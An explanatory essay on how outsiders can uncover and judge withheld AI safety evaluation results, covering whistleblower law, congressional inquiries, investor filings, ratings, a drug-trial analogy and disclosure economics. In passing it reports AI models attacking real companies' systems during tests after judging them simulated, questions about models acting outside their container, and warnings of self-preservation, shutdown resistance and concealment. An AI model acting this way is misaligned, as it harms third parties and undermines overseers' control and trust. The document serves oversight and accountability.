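Outsiders would learn a little more from the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues propose, because evaluators would list the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. If "recommendation 4 (security)" stayed on the list for three quarters, a journalist could ask about it without knowing its content.

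Outside review can also depend on whether a company's governing bodies ask for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, may request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, and thezvi thought it should next time.

An evaluator can report withheld results to a government only if its contract permits this or a law overrides the contract. California's SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. An evaluator could use this channel after an accident, but usually not for a withheld test score.

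### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal omissions that comparing documents would not, including a test that nobody logged. This requires only one person who knows about the omission and thinks it is dangerous or illegal, and is more likely when many employees can see the withheld material. In a risk report covering Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it had made the redacted text available to its technical employees generally and would ask reviewers inside and outside the company whether the redactions were appropriate.

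SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whistleblowers who use it monthly updates.

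The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs and notices a missing test might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

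An outside evaluator's staff are not the developer's employees, so SB 53 does not affect the nondisclosure agreement they work under. Two federal rules offer them some protection. A 2016 law shields individuals from trade-secret liability if they reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. An evaluator who thought a company had misled investors about a test could rely on this rule. But neither rule helps if the omission was legal, and neither requires the developer to work with the evaluator again.

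The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and the staff of suppliers. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. A whistleblower may also go public if the authorities fail to act within a set time, normally three months, or if the danger is imminent. The directive still requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke the law, and the European code lets developers omit much from their public summaries. National laws put the directive into effect, so it would probably not help a Californian evaluator in a dispute with a Californian developer.

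### Questions from Congress

Legislators usually start asking questions after an incident makes the news. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had attacked real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. US Representative Casar led a letter that asked Anthropic to release the logs and answer a list of questions by August 24 (Casar, 2026).

Anthropic replied on time but did not release the logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar could not tell which models and dates these covered, or whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents. Anthropic also had not said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized software container.

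The exchange still revealed that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic also told Casar that Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

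A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so a company can choose which questions to answer and how to describe events. According to a list by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Outsiders could not independently check the original claim without the logs.

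A congressional committee can subpoena a company, which can fight the subpoena in court but can't lawfully ignore it. Legislators can also question the evaluators. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate in September 2026 on the Hugging Face incident. A committee that wanted more information than METR's contract allowed it to disclose could subpoena METR, but frequent subpoenas might make developers less willing to share information with evaluators.

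### Filings for investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions in it. Saini and Wang (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", resist being shut down, and conceal or manipulate information. Such warnings describe what could go wrong and rarely give test results. Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold was much more specific.

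Lawyers look systematically for gaps in these filings. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) compares the confidential drafts that a company first submits to the SEC, and must later make public, with the final prospectus. Anthropic's table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of October 26. An amendment on November 2 filled it in, with a total of $895.4 billion. The article cautions that a change between drafts may reflect new business developments or a management decision rather than pressure from the SEC.

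People noticed the blank table because investors expect a prospectus to include such a table. AI safety reports have no standard layout, so a developer can leave out a biology test without leaving an empty row. Securities law also protects investors, who may not care about an alarming score on a model that makes money. Some leading developers don't file publicly. In June 2026, OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork for a listing, but Altman said in September that it would not go public that year.

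### Releasing secrets once they are old

Expiry dates for redactions have a precedent in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and the public eventually learns what was wrong.

An AI developer could also set a redaction to end at a particular event, such as a model's release. According to thezvi, the data METR saw at Anthropic included forecasts of how well a future model would perform. Publishing those forecasts before the model's release could help rivals, but afterwards they would reveal much less about Anthropic's plans. Outsiders could then use them to check how well Anthropic predicts its own progress, which matters because its safety policy depends partly on such predictions.

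Publishing withheld material after a delay is too late to influence the decision to release the model, but it can still show whether an evaluator described the hidden evidence fairly. Expecting that check should make everyone more careful about what they call immaterial. Delayed publication can easily be neglected, because after a year the people involved have moved on and nobody is waiting for the document. The state retention rules don't require developers to publish the originals afterwards. A contract should therefore name the person who will publish the material and make publication automatic unless the developer renews its objection in writing.

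### How outside ratings treat missing results

Several groups grade AI companies on safety or transparency without asking permission. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and their reasoning for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

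The median score for governance, the category that includes transparency, was 20%, although a company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might notice a missing result before any outsider could.

These percentages measure what companies promise in their frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a written commitment may not match what a company does. A company could earn points for promising to share its evaluation results and then withhold the worst of them, while a company that published everything without promising to would get no credit.

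The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose. For the 2025 edition, the researchers graded 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies. A company that discloses nothing on an indicator generally earns no point for it, whether it skipped the work or did it and kept the results secret.

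How a safety rating treats missing results can change which company ranks higher. Suppose a rating uses ten tests. Company A publishes all ten results and passes seven, while Company B publishes six and passes all of them. If the rating ignores missing results, B ranks higher, with 100% to A's 70%. If it counts them as failures, A ranks higher, with 70% to B's 60%. Counting them as failures gives companies a reason to publish, but it also penalizes a company that withheld a result for good security reasons. A rating could avoid this by showing the number of missing results next to the score.

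### What a registry revealed about antidepressants

Medical researchers have been able to measure how much goes missing, because a regulator had a list of the trials. American drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their plans for a trial before it starts, and must submit the results, good and bad, when they apply to sell the drug. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, used its files with four colleagues in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals:

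| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Turner and colleagues compared journal articles about antidepressant trials with the FDA's reviews. The journals had published results from 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA had reviewed 74 trials and concluded that 38 (51%) showed this. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing studies or the journals had rejected them.

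The 11 trials published as if positive are as instructive as the 22 unpublished failures. The FDA's files recorded what each trial was originally meant to measure, so Turner and colleagues could see when an article emphasized something else, which a list of trial names would not have revealed.

Registries don't guarantee that people publish, but they let outsiders measure how many results are missing. A 2007 law requires many trials to post results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had met the deadline, and 64% had reported at all. The researchers could calculate these figures from public records, which nobody can do for AI evaluations.

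No regulator receives a list of AI evaluations before they run. The EU's AI Office gets detailed results, but from a report in which the developer has already decided what is relevant. The fuller reports that AI regulators receive are mostly confidential, whereas the FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. The FDA can also refuse to let a company sell a drug if its application is incomplete, and no American agency has that power over AI models in general.

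AI evaluations are also harder to count than drug trials. A drug trial takes months, involves many patients and has a main outcome chosen in advance. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, change the prompt and run it again. A registry for AI would first have to define what counts as one evaluation, probably one question about one model version under one registered plan, with all repeated runs listed in the same entry.

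The antidepressant figures show that a literature can look almost uniformly positive when the underlying results are evenly split, even if no one invents data. They don't measure how many AI results are missing.

### Which routes need the developer's consent

The discovery about Anthropic's August report came from a reviewer whom Anthropic had invited, which is one of the routes most dependent on consent. Routes that need no consent either cost somebody a great deal, as whistleblowing can, or are limited to published material. Ranked from least to most dependent on the developer's consent, the routes are:

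| Route | What the developer controls |
|---|---|
| 1. Whistleblowing | Nothing directly, though it decides how many employees see the evidence |
| 2. A subpoena from a legislature | Whether to fight it in court |
| 3. Securities filings | The wording, within the limits of the law, and whether to sell shares to the public at all |
| 4. Comparing published versions | What each version contains |
| 5. Outside ratings | What it publishes, and whether it answers the raters' questions |
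| 6. A legislator's letter | Which questions it answers |
| 7. Escalation to a board or government | Usually the contract that says whom the evaluator may tell |
| 8. A reviewer with deeper access | Whether the review happens, what the reviewer sees and often which evidence it may publish |
| 9. Delayed release | Whether and when the material comes out, unless a contract sets a date |

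## Judging a conclusion when the evidence is withheld

When evaluators withhold evidence, they are often saying, in effect, that the risk is low but the reasons are private. That claim may deserve a lot of trust or very little, and readers who can't see the evidence can often tell which from the circumstances.

### Reporting facts and reporting conclusions

In a post on LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state, because the evaluator has turned private evidence into a public conclusion. He doesn't mean the term as a criticism and will probably replace it because it sounds so negative.

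Under this definition, readers don't have to be able to check the facts. In the invented hacking test, an evaluator who writes that the model passed 45 of 100 attempts has stated a fact, and readers need only believe that the evaluator isn't lying. An evaluator who writes "our private results show that the model's hacking ability is no cause for concern" is also asking them to trust its judgment. Some readers would find 45% worrying because the threshold for further testing was 50%, but they can't raise that objection without seeing the result.

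The withheld facts may belong to the developer or to the evaluator. Shlegeris puts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report in the first group. He puts the dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute in the second, presumably because evaluators keep their test questions secret.

Shlegeris considers the choice between laundering and transparency the core strategic question. Laundering lets people learn about a risk without the developer revealing commercially sensitive information, so it suits an evaluator who mainly wants to tell people how high the risk is and can't do that from public facts. An evaluator who mainly wants to push companies to behave better needs results that people can compare across companies. Shlegeris thinks such comparisons give developers more to lose by sharing secrets, so this evaluator may do better with public evidence.

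An evaluator can also make laundering less drastic by splitting a conclusion into parts. Apollo Research is assessing four claims at OpenAI, according to thezvi: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that hard tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If OpenAI removed the evidence about detection, readers should also become less confident that no model had tried, because monitors might have missed an attempt.

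### Why silence might be bad news

Economists have a simple argument for assuming the worst about withheld information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes someone selling a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may say nothing. If the box held three apples, the seller could get a better price by saying "at least three" than by staying silent. Buyers can therefore conclude that a silent seller's box is empty. By the same reasoning, they can take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

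The argument also works for safety results. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and readers at first assume that any developer who doesn't publish has the average score, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 publish to look better than that. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Everyone now knows that the developer who hasn't published scored 10.

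Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which data to show a buyer. If the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism" and the salesman's is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favorable results, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer published its best 10 of 40 comparable safety scores and the lowest was 90, readers should assume the other 30 were 90 or below.

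Extreme skepticism would have brought readers close to the truth with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2" turned out to be 1.97. But this is only one case, and the argument for extreme skepticism assumes that readers know the information exists, that disclosing it has few downsides for the developer, and that developers can't get away with lying. These assumptions are often false for AI evaluations.

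### Do readers know that the evidence exists?

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but an AI developer that withholds a bad result can look the same to outsiders as one that never ran the test.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have it.

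Suppose that safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest, and that a developer that didn't run the test can't prove it. If readers think there is a 75% chance that any given developer ran the test, developers with scores below 33 will stay silent. Out of every 100 developers, 25 have no result, and their models would have averaged 50 if tested. Another 25 are withholding results that average about 17. Readers who can't tell the two groups apart should assume a silent developer's score is 33, the average across both, so a developer with a lower score gains by staying silent.

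| Chance that the developer ran the test | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 41 | 30% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 80% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A published count of planned, invalid and withheld evaluations would move readers toward the bottom of this table, as does a marked redaction, because it shows that something has been removed. Readers have much less reason to assume the worst about a subject that a report never mentions.

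A developer can also avoid bad results by not testing for them. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries and warns that AI companies may influence which research is done as well as what they share. If a developer never tests whether its model can help make a weapon, it has no result to withhold, but the model may be just as dangerous as one whose bad results were withheld.

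### Does disclosure cost little?

Labeling a box of apples costs almost nothing, but publishing an AI result can help criminals or competitors. Robert Verrecchia modeled costly disclosure in 1983. In his model, when a company stays silent, investors can't tell whether it is hiding bad news or has good news that isn't worth the cost of disclosing, as Christina Zhu's slides on the model explain.

Suppose again that developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing a score harms a developer as much as losing 10 points of reputation. Developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and readers should assume an average score of 10 for them. If the harm equals 30 points, developers with scores below 60 stay silent, and readers should assume an average of 30. If it equals 50 points, nobody publishes, and readers learn nothing from silence.

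In AI, the harm from disclosure probably depends on what the results show, although in this model it is always the same. A record of a successful attempt to break into a bank's computers could be far more useful to criminals than a record of a failed one. Similarly, competitors have more to learn from a company whose research has sped up a lot. An honest security or commercial reason for secrecy can therefore be a sign that an AI model is unusually capable, which may be bad for safety.

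How much readers can infer from an omission also depends on what is missing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a paper on testing whether people can bypass models' safeguards, recommends publishing aggregate results and giving affected organizations and authorized reviewers controlled access to details such as the exact prompts. Readers should therefore not hold missing prompts against a developer. They have more reason to be suspicious if an overall pass rate is missing, because publishing one would usually do little harm.

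Sometimes the evaluator wants information withheld. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes information that evaluators and developers may want to keep from each other, including datasets and details of their activities. If the missing material is the evaluator's test set, its absence is not evidence that the developer has something to hide.

### Can developers get away with lying?

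Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth because buyers can check the claim later. An auditor with the transcripts, at least, can check a statement like "the model passed 45 of 100 attempts". "The remaining risk is low" is more like one of Grossman's examples of a claim that is hard to verify, a doctor saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Such a claim is too vague to prove false.

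The legal risk of lying has grown. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns companies that their AI transparency reports may now be compared with what they tell investors, customers and the public, and that discrepancies could lead to lawsuits or trouble with regulators. This risk, like California's ban on materially false statements, mainly deters specific false claims. A developer can reduce this risk by being vague, so readers should give vague assurances less weight than numbers.

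Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty when nobody can check their claims. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers should be suspicious if it won't. This might work for ordinary failures of AI systems, but not for catastrophes. The developer might be unable to pay for the damage, and ten years without a catastrophe would not show whether the yearly risk had been 1% or 0.1%.

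### Do readers draw the right conclusion?

Even if all three premises hold, readers also have to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was unfavorable, as the theory predicts when they can get away with it. Many of the receiving players were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback.

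Readers of safety reports get very little feedback of this kind. They may never find out what a redaction concealed, so they can't learn from experience how worried they should have been.

For suspicion to encourage disclosure, it also has to hurt the developer. Grossman's seller gets a lower price for an unlabeled box. An AI company may lose few customers over a missing safety result, particularly if the model performs well, and then it has little reason to publish the result, no matter what readers conclude from its absence.

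### What readers lose from a silent exit

A company that leaves an evaluation early also withholds information, and if its contract lets it leave without disclosure, the public may never know it left. To illustrate what readers lose, suppose that 100 companies start an evaluation (all numbers here are invented).

Twenty of the 100 companies have a bad finding, and half of those (10) leave. Of the other 80, 5% (4) leave for unrelated reasons. If the evaluator announces the exits, readers see 14 companies leave, 10 of which have a bad finding. Readers who learn that a company left should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it has a bad finding from 20% to 71%. Of the 86 companies that stay, 10 have a bad finding, so the chance for each of those falls to about 12%.

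If the exits are secret, readers can see which companies stayed, but they can't distinguish those that left from those that never took part. Suppose another 100 companies never took part, and 20 of them would also have had a bad finding. Then 30 of the 114 absent companies (26%) had or would have had a bad finding. Readers therefore have only a slight reason to worry about any absent company, whereas public exits would have given them a strong warning about the 14 that left.

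The results depend heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Chance of a bad finding after an announced exit | Chance after staying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 12% |
| 5% of companies have a bad finding, not 20% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% of companies have a bad finding | 91% | 34% |
| 90% of companies with a bad finding leave, not half | 82% | 3% |
| 25% of the other companies leave, not 5% | 33% | 14% |
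| 50% of the other companies leave | 20% | 20% |

How much readers can learn from an exit depends mostly on how much more likely a company is to leave if it has a bad finding. In the original example, it is ten times as likely (50% versus 5%), so an exit multiplies the odds of a bad finding by ten, from 1:4 to 10:4. In the last row, companies leave equally often whatever the finding, so readers learn nothing from an exit.

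Secrecy may also change which companies leave. If companies can leave quietly without harm to themselves, perhaps 90% of those with a bad finding would leave, instead of half. Only about 3% of the companies that stayed would then have a bad finding, while the share among all 100 would still be 20%. A reader who took the participants as typical would think the industry much safer than it was.

The 12% is the chance before anyone reads the report. If the evaluator can publish bad findings about the companies that stayed, readers will learn which companies those are. The 12% figure matters more when redactions could hide a bad finding.

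Repeating an evaluation can recover some of the information lost when evidence is withheld. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. If one of the four companies from the first round were missing from the second, people would notice and could ask why, though they wouldn't know whether it had left, declined or not been invited.

### How to score a company that discloses little

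People who rate AI companies have to score even a company that hasn't described its security or its tests. A best guess is probably the most accurate, but Shlegeris points out that it makes a company that is doing surprisingly badly better off keeping quiet. Assuming the worst removes that advantage, as does counting missing results as failures, but then nobody can take the ratings at face value, and companies can dismiss them more easily.

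AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), rated seven AI companies from public information. According to Shlegeris, it initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said they found the scorecard less credible or usable as a result. Shlegeris thinks such criticism is especially persuasive to a company's own employees, who know more than the rater does. They are also among the people best placed to improve the company's security.

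When Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, its scores for preparing to protect models against the most capable state hackers were 5% for Google DeepMind, 3% for Anthropic and zero for the other five companies. Readers couldn't tell from the score alone how much of Google's missing 95% reflected weak security and how much reflected security that Google hadn't described.

Google DeepMind made a similar complaint about other ratings. After SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave it a comparatively low score, a spokesperson told TIME that the recent reports didn't take all of its safety efforts into account. That may well be true, but Google could have prevented some of these omissions by publishing more. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments, and had released Gemini 2.5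 without sharing safety information.

Raters also get more information about some companies than others. Fortune (2025) reported that the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's AI safety index graded eight companies from public material and a survey that only five of them had answered. The panel had to grade the other three on public material alone.

A rater's best guess at a silent developer's score should be below average, because developers with bad results are more likely to keep quiet. In the example where readers thought there was a 75% chance that the developer had run the test, the right score for silence was 33, compared with an average of 50. But a developer whose true score was 10 would still gain by staying silent. A rater can remove that incentive completely only by giving silence the lowest possible score, which would be unfair to many of the developers that receive it.

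Shlegeris suspects it may be hard to get people to accept assessments that assume the worst, but thinks it is probably worth trying. Publishing two numbers would avoid most of the dispute. A rater could write "Security: 5% demonstrated in public; our best guess is 30% to 60%". People pressing the company to disclose more could quote the first number, and people deciding whether to trust it with sensitive data could use the second. The company could still object to the guess, but it would have to provide evidence to change it.

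### Questions to ask about a redacted report

| Question | A good answer and what it shows | A bad answer and what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts support the conclusion, and are they in the report? | The report gives the main numbers. Readers can judge the reasoning even if they can't check the numbers. | "Private evidence supports this." Readers are relying on the evaluator's judgment as well as its honesty. |
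| How much is missing, and where? | The evaluator marks and counts the gaps. Readers know which claims to doubt. | The report doesn't mention any gaps. There may be none, or the developer may have hidden them. |
| Does the reason for secrecy fit what is missing? | The developer removed an attack method but left the success rate. It is probably protecting a real secret. | It removed the success rate too, for "security". It may be hiding embarrassment. |
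| Could the evaluator have published the opposite conclusion? | Yes, without the developer's approval. A favorable conclusion is probably its real view. | No. The report may be public only because it was favorable. |
| Who started the evaluation, and who left? | The evaluator names everyone. Readers can treat an exit as a warning. | Companies could leave secretly. The participants may be safer than the rest of the industry. |
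| Could anyone prove the main claim false? | It is specific, such as "45 of 100". A lie would be risky. | It is vague, such as "acceptable" or "less than a factor of 2". Readers should assume the worst figure that fits the words. |
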